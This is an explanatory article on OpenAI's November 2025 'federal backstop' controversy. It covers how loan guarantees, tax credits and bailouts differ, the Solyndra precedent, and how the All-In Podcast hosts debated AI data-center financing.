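# The All-In Podcast on OpenAI's "federal backstop" remark and the financing of AI data centers

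## OpenAI's spending plans and how a government loan guarantee works

In finance, a backstop is a promise by a third party to cover a debt or other commitment if the borrower cannot. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government might provide one for the debt that pays for AI data centers, which in practice would have meant a federal loan guarantee. The remark became a political problem for OpenAI. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, publicly ruled out a bailout and then argued the point on the All-In Podcast, which he co-hosts.

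That podcast is All-In, a talk show about technology, markets and politics. Its hosts are Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg (All-In, 2025), all of them technology investors. Sacks's informal title in Washington was AI and crypto czar. His two roles overlapped in public well before November. In July 2025, the administration presented its AI strategy, which Sacks had helped to write, at a live event that All-In co-hosted (Goldman, 2025). Sacks sat on the stage with his co-hosts, and Vice President JD Vance was among the guests.

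### The question on BG2

OpenAI's finances had already come up on another podcast, BG2. In the episode *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella* (2025), released on 31 October, the investor Brad Gerstner interviewed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft. Gerstner asked how a company with a reported $13 billion of revenue could make $1.4 trillion of spending commitments, which he called the biggest question he had heard all week.

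Altman answered that revenue was well above that figure and added, "if you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer." Gerstner's firm, Altimeter Capital, had invested an undisclosed sum in OpenAI's 2024 funding round, which valued the company at $157 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman sometimes wishes OpenAI were public*). By the time of the interview, the valuation was $500 billion. Gerstner therefore stood to gain from a good answer, and a week later he was defending the spending on All-In.

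Altman's offer to find a buyer got most of the attention, but he also gave a reason for the spending. He said OpenAI was making a "forward bet" that revenue would keep growing steeply, from ChatGPT, a cloud computing business, consumer devices and AI that automates science. He conceded that the company might be wrong, but said the opposite risk was having too little computing power to earn the revenue. Nadella added that OpenAI had beaten every business plan he had seen from it.

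Gerstner's revenue figure was right for the calendar year. *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported from leaked accounts that OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025, up from $3.7 billion in 2024, and made an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Altman may have been thinking of the run rate, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve and is much higher than the year's total for a company growing this fast. *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale* (Seetharaman, 2025) put the expected run rate at $20 billion by the end of the year, though both figures are far below the $1.4 trillion in planned spending.

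### What OpenAI had committed to

Altman gave the $1.4 trillion total on a livestream on 28 October, as the cost of 30 gigawatts of computing. The industry measures data centers by the electric power they can draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Altman's total works out to about $47 billion a gigawatt, consistent with Seetharaman's figure of more than $40 billion.

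Oracle had the largest contract with a published price. OpenAI (2025) valued it at more than $300 billion over five years, for up to 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. The contract is part of Stargate, a $500 billion data-center program that OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank had launched at the White House in January. OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure cloud services under its new agreement with Microsoft, over an unstated period (OpenAI, 2025). On 3 November it added a seven-year, $38 billion contract for computing from Amazon (OpenAI, 2025).

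Those three contracts total $588 billion. OpenAI had announced much of the rest in gigawatts, without a price: at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 10 of custom chips designed by Broadcom and six of AMD chips. Some of these deals overlap, so adding them all up would overstate the total. Oracle's data centers, for instance, run on Nvidia chips.

Some of these commitments were also not firm. The Nvidia deal was a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as each gigawatt of capacity came into use (OpenAI, 2025). Critics called such deals circular because the supplier is funding its own customer. The investor Tunguz added up the commitments supplier by supplier and got $1.15 trillion for 2025 to 2035, but he had to guess the length of the Microsoft contract.

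The annual burden of spending $1.4 trillion depends heavily on how many years it is spread over. Gerstner said "four or five years" in his question. Altman wrote on 6 November that it was about eight, according to *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout* (Bajwa, 2025). Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion is $280 billion a year over five years or $175 billion a year over eight, about 21 and 13 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Actual spending would start lower and climb, giving revenue some time to catch up. But revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year, as Altman was forecasting for 2030.

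Data centers cost money before they earn any, and companies other than OpenAI have often borrowed to cover that cost. Fortune (2025), citing a Financial Times count, listed $30 billion already borrowed by SoftBank, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and $28 billion in loans taken by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and the data-center developer Crusoe. These companies build or finance the capacity and expect OpenAI to pay for its use. Their lenders therefore depend indirectly on OpenAI earning the revenue it forecasts, and they charge for that risk.

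### What a guarantee does to the price of a loan

A loan guarantee is a contract, made before there is any trouble, under which the guarantor repays the lender if the borrower defaults. To see what it is worth, take a loan of one dollar for one year. With probability 1 − p the borrower repays the dollar with interest at rate r. With probability p the borrower defaults, and the lender recovers only a share R of the dollar, usually by selling whatever secured the loan. The lender could instead have bought something safe, such as Treasury bills, and finished the year with 1 + f. A lender who cares only about the average outcome breaks even when

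(1 − p)(1 + r) + pR = 1 + f

Suppose the safe rate f is 4%, the chance of default p is 5% and the recovery R is 40%. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates for any actual AI loan. Then 0.95 × (1 + r) + 0.02 = 1.04, and r is about 7.4%. If the government guarantees the whole loan, principal and interest, without charging a fee, the lender gets paid whether or not the borrower defaults, so competition among lenders should push the rate down to the safe 4%.

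On a loan of $10 billion, the borrower's interest bill falls by about $337 million. It would have paid that interest only in the 95% of cases in which it did not default, so the expected saving is about $320 million. The government pays nothing in those cases. In the other 5%, it owes the lender $10.4 billion and recovers $4 billion from the assets, for a net loss of $6.4 billion. Its expected loss is 5% of that, which is also $320 million. In this model, the guarantee moves the risk from the lender to the taxpayer without reducing it, and the borrower saves the interest it would have paid the lender for bearing that risk.

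If the government charged a fee equal to its expected loss, there would be no subsidy. Borrowers might still want the guarantee, because lenders ask for more than break-even when a loan is very large or the business is new, and a government can bear that risk more easily. A lower interest rate may also make default a little less likely. But a lender with a full guarantee has little reason to check whether the borrower's plans make sense. A partial guarantee gives it more reason to check. If the government covers 80% of the lender's shortfall, the same inputs give an interest rate of about 4.6%, and the lender still loses around 13 cents on the dollar in a default.

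The formula also shows how talk of a rescue can lower a company's borrowing rate without any contract. Suppose lenders think a company is too big to fail, meaning its collapse would do so much damage that the government would probably step in. If they see a 50% chance of a full rescue after a default, the break-even rate drops from 7.4% to about 5.6%. Taxpayers then carry a risk that nobody has voted on, and they receive no fee for it.

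A guarantee can make a loan larger as well as lower its interest rate. Say a data center cost $100 million and would fetch $40 million in a forced sale. If the owners defaulted, a lender who had lent the full $100 million would recover 40%, while one who had lent $50 million would recover 80%. The smaller loan could break even at an interest rate of about 5.3%. Lenders without a guarantee therefore limit the share of an asset's value they will lend, and the owners put up the rest. With a full guarantee, the resale value no longer matters to the lender, so the limit can rise and the owners have less of their own money at stake.

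AI chips make this worse because they lose value much faster than a warehouse or a power plant. Altman spoke of a "five-year lifecycle" for the equipment, as quoted in Briefly's *5 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream*. If a chip loses a fifth of its original price each year and the borrower repays the loan in equal parts over ten years, then after three years the chip is worth 40% of that price while the borrower still owes 70% of the loan.

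Borrowers would be most likely to default during a glut of computing, which is also when used chips would sell for least. In the formula, p would rise as R fell. Altman said on BG2 that a glut would come "for sure", though he could not say whether in two to three years or in five to six. He also estimated that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls around 40-fold a year, and called that a scary rate for anyone building infrastructure. Better software accounts for some of that fall, so chip prices need not drop nearly as fast.

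### Other kinds of public support

Forms of public help for a company differ in when the money is paid and who bears the loss if the company fails, though people often call all of them bailouts.

| Form | When public money moves | If the company fails | If the company thrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | Only on default | Taxpayers repay the lender | Taxpayers keep the fee, if there was one |
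| Bailout | After the trouble has started | Taxpayers may lose what they put in | Depends on terms struck in a crisis |
| Tax credit | When the company makes the investment | The credit is usually already spent | Taxpayers get no direct share |
| Equity stake | When the government buys shares | Taxpayers lose as owners, behind the lenders | Taxpayers share the gain |
| Government purchase | When the government pays for goods or services | Taxpayers lose any prepayment | Taxpayers have what they bought |

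A government commits to a loan guarantee when the loan is made, but agrees to a bailout only once a company is in trouble. It can therefore sincerely rule out bailouts and still issue guarantees, although both can lead it to spend public money because a company could not pay. Officials can set a guarantee's terms and price in advance, and the guarantee lowers the cost of borrowing from the first day, even if the government never has to pay out.

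The Chips Act tax credit, formally the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, lowers the tax bill of a company that builds a semiconductor factory. Unlike a loan guarantee, it costs the government money whether or not the company defaults, and it leaves the risk of default with the factory's lenders.

### Solyndra

The best-known failure of an American loan guarantee involved Solyndra, a solar panel maker in Fremont, California. In September 2009 the Department of Energy guaranteed 100% of a $535 million loan to the company. The lender was the Federal Financing Bank, a government corporation under the Treasury, so no private bank had money at risk in the loan. According to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Consultation on Solyndra Loan Guarantee Was Rushed* (2012), the Federal Financing Bank made the loan because federal rules require all fully guaranteed loans to go through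 it.

Treasury officials saw the problem beforehand. They wanted debt to cover 65% of the project, not 73%, and they preferred a partial guarantee. They had about a day to review the deal, because the Energy Department wanted to put out a press release. One internal email said "the train really has left the station on this deal." Treasury officials later told the auditors that they had had enough time and that the Energy Department had dealt with their comments, but the auditors were not convinced.

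Solyndra had drawn about $528 million of its loan by the time it filed for bankruptcy in September 2011. Seven months earlier, the Energy Department had restructured the loan and given investors priority over part of the government's claim. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015) put the loss to taxpayers at more than $500 million, so the recovery was far below the 40% assumed above. Its investigators found that the company had given the department inaccurate and misleading information, and that the department had missed chances to notice.

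A guarantor should expect some defaults, so one failure doesn't mean the whole program failed. By December 2011 the Energy Department had guaranteed 28 projects for a total of $16.1 billion. Treasury knew of no credit losses apart from Solyndra, although Beacon Power, with a guarantee of $43 million, had also gone bankrupt. But that program spread its risk over many separate energy projects, while loans for OpenAI's 30 gigawatts would largely depend on the same customer being able to pay. Each gigawatt would also cost more than $40 billion, so the program's entire $16.1 billion would have paid for less than half of one.

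## The remark, the retraction and OpenAI's letter to the White House

Friar raised the idea of a federal guarantee on Wednesday 5 November 2025, in an interview at Tech Live, the Wall Street Journal's technology conference. Climateer Investing's *OpenAI Isn’t Yet Working Toward an IPO* (2025) quotes the Journal's report that OpenAI hoped the government would help guarantee the financing of the chips in its data centers. Uncertainty about how fast AI chips would lose value made it more expensive to borrow to buy them.

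A transcript of the exchange appears in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm in suggesting federal government “backstop”* (2025). Friar said OpenAI was looking for "an ecosystem of banks, private equity," and perhaps government. The interviewer, Sarah Krouse, asked whether she meant a federal subsidy. Friar said she meant "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen." She said the guarantee would lower the cost of the financing and raise the loan-to-value, the share of an asset's value that a lender will lend. Krouse asked if that was "some federal backstop for chip investment," and Friar answered, "Exactly."

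Friar had accurately described what a guarantee does for a borrower, and it is hard to read her remark as being about anything else. Krouse then asked whether OpenAI was discussing such a backstop with the White House. Friar said the White House was always bringing the company in for its expert view. When Krouse asked if anything tangible was in the works, Friar said no, there was "nothing to announce."

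She retracted the remark on LinkedIn that night. "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments," she wrote, adding that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". She said she had meant that American strength in technology depends on industrial capacity, which government and the private sector both have to help build. She had said something similar on stage, just after "Exactly", when she praised the government for treating AI as almost a strategic asset in competition with China. But this was a minor part of the clip, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'* noted. The point about industrial capacity also does not explain why she had talked about loan-to-value.

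Altman had made matters harder for her in an interview released the same week. He told the economist Tyler Cowen that the federal government becomes "the insurer of last resort" once something gets big enough, citing past financial crises. He expected AI to get that big, according to Common Dreams.

### What Sacks ruled out

Sacks responded on X on Thursday morning, 6 November. "There will be no federal bailout for AI," he wrote, according to CNBC's *Trump AI czar Sacks says ‘no federal bailout for AI’* (2025). His reason was that the United States had at least five major companies building frontier models, the most capable AI systems. "If one fails, others will take its place," he wrote. He said the administration did want to make permitting and power generation easier, so that companies could build quickly without pushing up household electricity rates.

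He finished by giving OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, saying he didn't think anyone had been asking for a bailout, which "would be ridiculous", and that company executives could "clarify their own comments", as quoted in The Blaze's *Trump tech czar slams OpenAI scheme for federal 'backstop' on spending*.

Taken literally, Sacks's rejection of a bailout still left the administration free to offer guarantees, which were what Friar had described. The next day, Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) cited anonymous US officials who said the administration had no plans to consider a financial backstop for AI companies, a term that covers guarantees as well.

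### Altman's long post

Altman published his own clarification on Thursday afternoon. "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters," he wrote. He said that governments should not pick winners or losers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he wrote, adding that other companies would continue serving customers, which was also Sacks's argument.

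Altman wrote that the "one area where we have discussed loan guarantees" was the construction of semiconductor factories in the United States, and that OpenAI and other companies had answered a government call on this. He said this was different from guaranteeing "private-benefit datacenter buildouts". Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* quoted the passage.

Altman was more favorable to governments owning computing capacity. According to CIOL (2025), he said they could build a national reserve of computing power or buy a lot of it and decide how to use it, and that cheap public capital would be reasonable for that purpose as long as the gains also went to the public. OpenAI could still profit from such a plan as a supplier. In May 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, revived the idea in a letter to the leaders of both parties in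 Congress. Lehane (2026) urged them to secure "strategic compute" for national security, meaning chips, data centers and power that the government could call on, and compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. He did not ask for a particular sum or mention loan guarantees.

Altman also addressed his remark to Cowen in the post, saying he had been thinking of catastrophes that only a government could handle, such as a huge cyberattack carried out with AI. That is a sensible role for a government, but it fits poorly with what he had told Cowen, because governments that stepped in during financial crises were mostly rescuing financial companies and their creditors.

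To explain how OpenAI would cover its costs without government help, Altman forecast annualized revenue above $20 billion by the end of 2025 and hundreds of billions by 2030. Even $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean, would require growth of about 58% a year for five years. He named much the same sources of growth as on BG2, along with robotics and sales to businesses, and said OpenAI might also sell more shares or borrow more. If the forecast was wrong, he wrote, "the market—not the government—will deal with it".

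### Lehane's letter of 27 October

An X user then pointed out a letter on OpenAI's website, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) made it national news on the evening of Friday 7 November. Lehane had sent the letter to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, on 27 October, nine days before Friar's interview. It is marked at the top as approved for public release.

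Most of the letter is about electricity. Lehane (2025) wanted the United States to add 100 gigawatts of generating capacity a year, because it had added only 51 gigawatts in 2024 while China had added 429. The letter also covers worker training, permits, security rules and a proposed "Classified Stargate", in which private investors and the government would build secure data centers for defense and intelligence work.

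Two requests in the section on manufacturing caused the controversy. In one, Lehane asked the White House to work with Congress to extend the Chips Act tax credit beyond semiconductor factories to AI data centers, AI server production, grid parts such as transformers, and more of the chip supply chain. He said this would "lower the effective cost of capital" and draw in private money.

The other request was for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees", which Lehane said would give manufacturers the certainty and capital to expand quickly. His examples were metals, rare earths, semiconductor inputs and grid equipment. Some of the money could come through the Energy Department's Loan Programs Office, which guaranteed Solyndra's loan. Lehane did not list data centers in this passage.

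### Why reports gave the credit as 25% or 35%

Lehane did not specify a rate for the tax credit. Bloomberg gave 35%, while 3DTested gave 25% and referred to Treasury rules from 2024. Both figures come from section 48D of the tax code. Congress originally set the credit at 25% of the qualifying investment, and the Treasury repeated that figure in its final rule of October 2024 (Justia, 2024).

A law of 4 July 2025 then raised the rate to 35%, but only for property that companies place in service after 31 December 2025, according to the notes to the statute on CounselStack. A chip factory that opened on the day of Lehane's letter would still have earned 25%, but Congress was unlikely to widen the credit before the new year, so 35% is the better figure for what OpenAI was requesting.

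The credit also does not apply to property whose construction begins after 31 December 2026, according to the text of the law on PolicyRisk. Widening the credit would not have helped data centers that OpenAI's partners started after that date unless Congress also extended the deadline.

Even so, the tax credit OpenAI requested could have been worth more than the guarantee it said it did not want. If all of a $10 billion data center qualified, a 35% credit would come to $3.5 billion. In the earlier worked example, the guarantee saved the borrower about $320 million on a one-year, $10 billion loan. If the borrower instead repaid the loan in equal parts over ten years, with the same chance of default each year, the expected saving would be less than $1.8 billion. These estimates of the guarantee's value use illustrative inputs and leave out the value of being able to borrow more.

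The credit goes to the taxpayer that puts the property into service, which for much of OpenAI's capacity would be a company such as Oracle rather than OpenAI itself. OpenAI would gain if those companies passed the saving on in lower prices, which is more likely for new contracts than for those it had already signed. SiliconANGLE (2025) nevertheless expected OpenAI to be among the largest beneficiaries.

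### Did OpenAI contradict itself?

The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025) reported that critics, including the AI commentator Gary Marcus, said the letter contradicted Altman's denial. Senator Elizabeth Warren later cited the tax-credit request in a letter posted on the Senate Banking Committee website. Altman answered the critics on X on 7 November. He said that reviving American industry "across the entire stack", from chip factories to turbines and steel, would help many companies, including OpenAI, but that this was "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI", as quoted on LexisNexis.

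Whether he was right depends on the kind of support, and the critics tended to run several kinds together.

| Support | Who would get it | What OpenAI had requested | What Altman wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantees for OpenAI's data centers | OpenAI or the companies building for it | Friar backed guarantees for chip financing, then retracted | OpenAI did not want them |
| Guarantees for suppliers | Makers of metals, chip inputs and grid equipment | Lehane's October letter | On 6 November, only chip factories; on 7 November, support for the whole supply chain |
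| Tax credit for AI data centers | Whoever puts them into service | Lehane's October letter | Nothing on 6 November; on 7 November, that public support for supply chains was not a guarantee for OpenAI |

On data centers, the letter does not contradict Altman's denial, because he had disclaimed guarantees and Lehane had requested a tax credit, which leaves the risk of default with the lenders. Still, anyone who read only Altman's post could reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that OpenAI wanted no public money for its data centers. The Decoder placed the requests somewhere between "no subsidies" and targeted industrial policy, which seems about right.

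In his first post, Altman named chip factories as the only area where OpenAI had discussed guarantees, but ten days earlier Lehane had proposed them for makers of copper, steel and transformers as well. Altman's statement could still be accurate if he meant only private discussions with officials.

A less famous document is harder to reconcile with the denial. *Electrons Are Destiny* (September 2025), an OpenAI policy paper, supports wider federal loan guarantees so that AI companies could "confidently purchase US-made chips at scale." The proposal appears under the heading "Credit enhancement for chips." Credit enhancement means outside support that makes a loan safer for the lender. The borrowers would be the companies buying the chips, and OpenAI was one of the biggest buyers in the world. OpenAI listed lower financing costs for AI companies among the benefits.

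An AI data center exists to run chips, so a federal guarantee on the loans that pay for them is at least a partial guarantee of the data center. OpenAI had supported such a guarantee in print two months before Altman wrote that it did not want any. Altman's possible defense was that the September paper presents the guarantees as a way to assure chip factories of customers, so they could count as "supporting the buildout of semiconductor fabs", the exception he had allowed. They would also have covered only American chips, at a time when East Asia made the vast majority of the most advanced ones.

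### A slip of the tongue or a trial balloon

Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, wrote in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout* that Friar had "inadvertently caused a news cycle" (Albergotti, 2025). The transcript partly supports the idea that her remark was an accident. Friar was searching for words, Krouse was the first to say "federal", and Friar said that nothing was under way. The remark also did not obviously help OpenAI. But Friar introduced the words "backstop" and "guarantee" herself, and she explained the financial benefits without prompting.

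*Sam Altman Denies OpenAI Needs A Government Bailout* (2025), by the financial blog ZeroHedge, called Friar's comment "a carefully planted trial balloon", meant to test the market's reaction and get people used to the idea of a later rescue. The blog could point to a motive, since OpenAI's commitments far exceeded its revenue, but it had no evidence that anyone had planned the remark. The speed of the retraction doesn't help show whether it was planned, because people who float a trial balloon also back away when the reaction is bad.

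The September paper weakens both accounts because it shows that OpenAI already supported guarantees for chip purchases. OpenAI had little need to float an idea it had already published, and Friar could hardly have invented it by accident. "Backstop" may well have been a poor choice of word, but she was most likely giving a blunter version of the policy, without the condition that the chips be American or the argument about helping factories.

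None of this shows what OpenAI was telling officials in private. Common Dreams reported that Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, worried that the industry had already begun talks with the administration about loan guarantees. Altman confirmed in his post that there had been discussions about guarantees for chip factories. For data centers, there is only Friar's answer on stage that nothing was "going on right now", which the public documents neither confirm nor refute.

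## What was argued on the All-In episode of 7 November 2025

The hosts recorded the episode on Thursday 6 November, about 15 minutes after Altman published his long post and a day before Lehane's letter became national news. Calacanis moderated the discussion with Palihapitiya, Sacks and a guest, Gerstner. They spent roughly the first 36 minutes on OpenAI, its finances and the politics around them, according to All-In's chapter list.

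Gerstner said he was an investor in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to the transcript in StationLM's *Does OpenAI Need a Bailout?* (2025). He had also talked to Friar that morning, and he passed on a friendly reading of her remark: she had been trying to describe a partnership between government and the private sector, and "backstop" was the wrong word.

### Would rivals replace a failed company?

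Sacks repeated the argument from his post that if one of the five major frontier companies failed, its rivals would replace it. If one went bankrupt, he said, "the chips are going to fall where they may." He called AI perhaps the most competitive sector of the American economy.

If OpenAI alone failed, this would be mostly right. Its users could move to Claude or Gemini. Its lenders might not lose too much either, because the rivals that took its customers would need more computing power and could rent the data centers built for OpenAI. The recovery R in the loan formula given earlier would stay fairly high.

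The argument is much weaker if the companies fail for the same reason. Suppose each of the five has a 10% chance of failing. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of an industry-wide slump, and each company has a 55% chance of failing in a slump and a 5% chance otherwise. Each company's overall risk is still 10%, but the chance that all five fail is now about one in 200. These numbers are invented, but AI companies do share suppliers and lenders, and they depend on the same growth in demand.

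At least one AI service would probably survive even a bad slump, since Google can fund its own from search advertising. But the surviving companies would have spare computing capacity and little use for OpenAI's, so the lenders behind OpenAI's data centers would be selling chips that nobody wanted. Governments tend to rescue companies more because of losses like these than because a product might disappear. The US had plenty of banks in 2008, and the government still rescued some of them because their losses threatened everyone who had lent to them.

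Gerstner himself raised the possibility that revenue could flatten at Anthropic, xAI and Google alike, and said data center construction would then be "a lot slower." A slowdown would limit the damage from projects that hadn't been started, but the loans on finished ones would still have to be repaid, and a sudden stop would hurt Nvidia and the other suppliers.

Competition also threatens the revenue that is supposed to repay the loans. Calacanis told Gerstner he had heard that about 75% of OpenAI's revenue came from consumers, which at $20 a month implied some 60 million subscriptions. He asked why subscribers would keep paying $240 a year if Google gave away something as good. He added that startups were avoiding OpenAI's programming interface because they expected the company to compete with them. Gerstner answered that ChatGPT had become the verb for using AI, that its users tended to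 stay, and that he didn't have to pick a winner yet.

That is a fair answer from someone who owns shares in most of the contenders, but a bank that has lent against a data center for OpenAI is relying on one of them. If OpenAI is easy to replace, the public has less reason to worry about losing its services, but its lenders have more reason to worry about their money. So Sacks had a good reason for the government to let OpenAI fail through its own mistakes. He didn't discuss what the government would do if the whole industry got into trouble, which is when a promise of no bailout would be hardest to keep.

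### "Build out, not bail out"

Sacks also said that nobody had asked for a bailout, which is true if "bailout" excludes loan guarantees. He said he didn't know what Friar had meant by a backstop, which is odd because she had explained it on stage.

Calacanis asked whether there had been talk of loans like Solyndra's. "Nobody's discussed any of that with me," Sacks said. This may well have been true, although Lehane had written to another White House office to request loan guarantees for manufacturers.

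Calacanis saw no need for government money because so many people wanted to buy shares in OpenAI at a $500 billion valuation, roughly 38 times its revenue. But Friar had been talking about debt, and demand for shares doesn't mean that lenders will lend. A shareholder can accept a large risk of losing everything for a small chance of a huge gain, while a lender never earns more than the interest. OpenAI also couldn't easily have paid for everything by selling shares. To raise $700 billion at that valuation, it would have had to give the new shareholders about 58% of the company.

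Sacks still wanted the government to make permitting and power generation easier, which he now summed up as "build out, not bail out." In particular, he wanted AI companies to be free to build behind-the-meter power, which is generated at the data center for its own use. He hoped this would prevent local opposition over electricity rates. Gerstner agreed that power was the main constraint, and suggested that the government could put money from its tariff deal with Japan into nuclear plants without taking risk onto its own balance sheet.

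Faster access to power would help somewhat with financing, because a finished data center without electricity earns nothing while its debt accrues interest. But it would do little about the uncertain resale value of AI chips. A company that builds its own power plant also has to raise more money at the start.

Sacks wanted to separate the bailout from the dispute over whether one federal AI law should override state laws. Some Republican politicians had attacked both together as favors to technology companies. Sacks also opposed a bailout but thought they were wrong about the federal law. He said about a quarter of state AI bills were in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois, all run by Democrats. He expected companies to build their models to those states' rules, so Republican states would be subject to them too. If Republicans came to see a federal law as another bailout, he would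 lose votes he needed to pass it.

### Gerstner's arithmetic

Gerstner tried to show that OpenAI could afford its $1.4 trillion of commitments. He assumed the spending would be spread over five or six years and estimated that OpenAI's partners would bear about half of it, leaving OpenAI with $700 billion. That might mean $150 billion a year in the later years. The Information, a technology news site, had reported leaked internal forecasts of more than $100 billion in annual revenue. If OpenAI had $150 billion in revenue and $150 billion in capital spending, Gerstner said, the plan "begins to pencil out a little bit more."

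Altman's new post gave the period as about eight years, but nobody on the episode redid the calculation. The longer period helps OpenAI a good deal. However, revenue equal to capital spending leaves nothing for salaries, marketing and other running costs. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that these costs take 40% of revenue.

| Period | Yearly cost of the full $1.4 trillion | Yearly cost of half | Yearly revenue needed to cover half |
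|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | $280 billion | $140 billion | $233 billion |
| Six years | $233 billion | $117 billion | $194 billion |
| Eight years | $175 billion | $88 billion | $146 billion |

So even on the easiest terms in the table, $100 billion of revenue would not be enough. OpenAI could cover the gap for some years by borrowing or selling shares, as growing companies often do, but only if investors remain willing to fund it.

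The least reliable number is the half that partners would bear, for which Gerstner gave no source. Oracle, for example, pays for buildings and chips first because OpenAI has agreed to pay it more than $300 billion, so Oracle's money is closer to an advance than a contribution. By contrast, OpenAI would not have to repay Nvidia's planned investment of up to $100 billion, though it would give up shares in return. If OpenAI eventually had to pay for everything, it would need about $292 billion of revenue a year for the eight-year plan, on the same assumption about running costs.

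Gerstner's other defense was that OpenAI could renegotiate. If the revenue didn't arrive, he expected the company to "extend, recut the deals," and he was certain that all of them were somewhat flexible. Calacanis pointed out that they hadn't seen the contracts. Some of the deals were certainly flexible, including Nvidia's letter of intent.

A delay costs little before anyone has ordered the chips, but it gets expensive afterward. If a chip loses a fifth of its original price each year, leaving it idle for two years wastes 40% of what it cost, and whoever borrowed to buy it still owes interest. OpenAI's freedom to delay is therefore a risk for Oracle and its lenders. Lenders who expect OpenAI to postpone its payments will charge more, and Friar had wanted a guarantee to bring down that extra cost.

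Later in the discussion, Gerstner called the $1.4 trillion a "red herring" and "kind of a fake made-up number", because it added up every deal OpenAI had announced. But the total came from Altman, and Gerstner had asked about it on BG2. His claim that OpenAI would not necessarily have to pay all of it was better supported.

He also admitted that anyone forecasting these companies three years out, including the companies themselves, "is totally guessing". He saw this as a reason to bet over five to ten years, but his own calculation relied on a three-year forecast. To get from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028, OpenAI would have to almost double its revenue every year. If that takes longer, shareholders can wait, but a borrower would still have to make any payment due in the third year.

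### A public stake in OpenAI

One speaker, apparently Palihapitiya, disagreed with the others about public money. He said it would be great if there were a way for taxpayers "to own a piece of" OpenAI. He praised the officials who had negotiated government stakes in the chipmaker Intel and the rare-earths miner MP Materials, and pointed out that both investments had risen a lot in value. He thought the same people would probably come out ahead in a deal with OpenAI.

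Unlike a guarantee, a stake would give taxpayers part of any gain. At a valuation of $500 billion, $10 billion would buy about 2% of OpenAI, and the stake would double in value if the company did. If OpenAI failed, taxpayers would probably lose the whole $10 billion.

Two recent investments that had gone up in a rising market are weak evidence of how a third would do. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the co-host Rebecca Patterson asked how anyone would know if taxpayers were getting a good return, and whether government stakes would distort capital markets.

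If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a reason to keep the company alive, so lenders might treat OpenAI as too big to fail and charge it less interest than its rivals. That would undermine the competition Sacks was relying on and make his promise of no bailout harder to believe.

Gerstner replied that Altman's post showed OpenAI wanted the government to help it build faster and was "not looking for the government to invest." That was a reasonable reading of the post, but Altman had first pitched a government stake to Trump in early 2025, according to a report by the news site NOTUS described in Fortune (2026). The later talks were mainly about AI companies voluntarily giving shares to the government. Unlike the proposal on the podcast for the government to invest, this would put no taxpayer money at risk.

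### The fall in AI shares

The episode opened with jokes that Gerstner had crashed the stock market by asking Altman his question. Palihapitiya blamed neither man. He said investors were becoming more cautious because they were still working out what return all the AI spending would earn, and because they were starting their year-end selling early to lock in profits and claim losses against tax. Shortform's *Does OpenAI Need a Bailout?* (2025) also reports his prediction that the caution would pass, and on the episode he said he expected this by February.

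The timing supports what he said about Gerstner and Altman. American technology shares peaked on 29 October, according to Morningstar's *Why tech stocks have been falling*, two days before the BG2 interview came out. Investors were also selling cryptocurrency (Nazareth, 2025, *Nasdaq 100 set for worst week since April meltdown*), so the retreat went beyond AI.

AI companies in particular still had a bad week. The S&P 500 fell 1.6% and the Nasdaq Composite 3%, its worst week since April. Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Palantir, Oracle and Meta together lost more than $820 billion in value, according to NBC News' *AI stocks lost more than $820 billion this week*. Calacanis had said that Thursday that OpenAI's partners were down between 6% and 20%. Over the full week, Oracle fell 9%, Nvidia 7% and Broadcom 6%, according to Osipov's *Nasdaq has worst week since April*, so the lower end of Calacanis's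 range was about right for those three.

Of Palihapitiya's two reasons, doubts about the return on AI spending fit the news better. Selling to claim tax losses should mostly hit shares that have done badly, and technology shares were still up 22% for the year. Profit-taking is more plausible, but the strategists Morningstar cited talked about high valuations and appetite for risk. City AM's *Tech stocks fall again as AI bubble fears mount* linked the selling to worries about corporate debt and the scale of AI spending. The government shutdown also played a part. NBC Palm Springs' *Nasdaq Suffers Worst Week Since April as AI Stocks Slide* (2025) reported that the market recovered somewhat on Friday after Senate Democrats offered a deal to end it.

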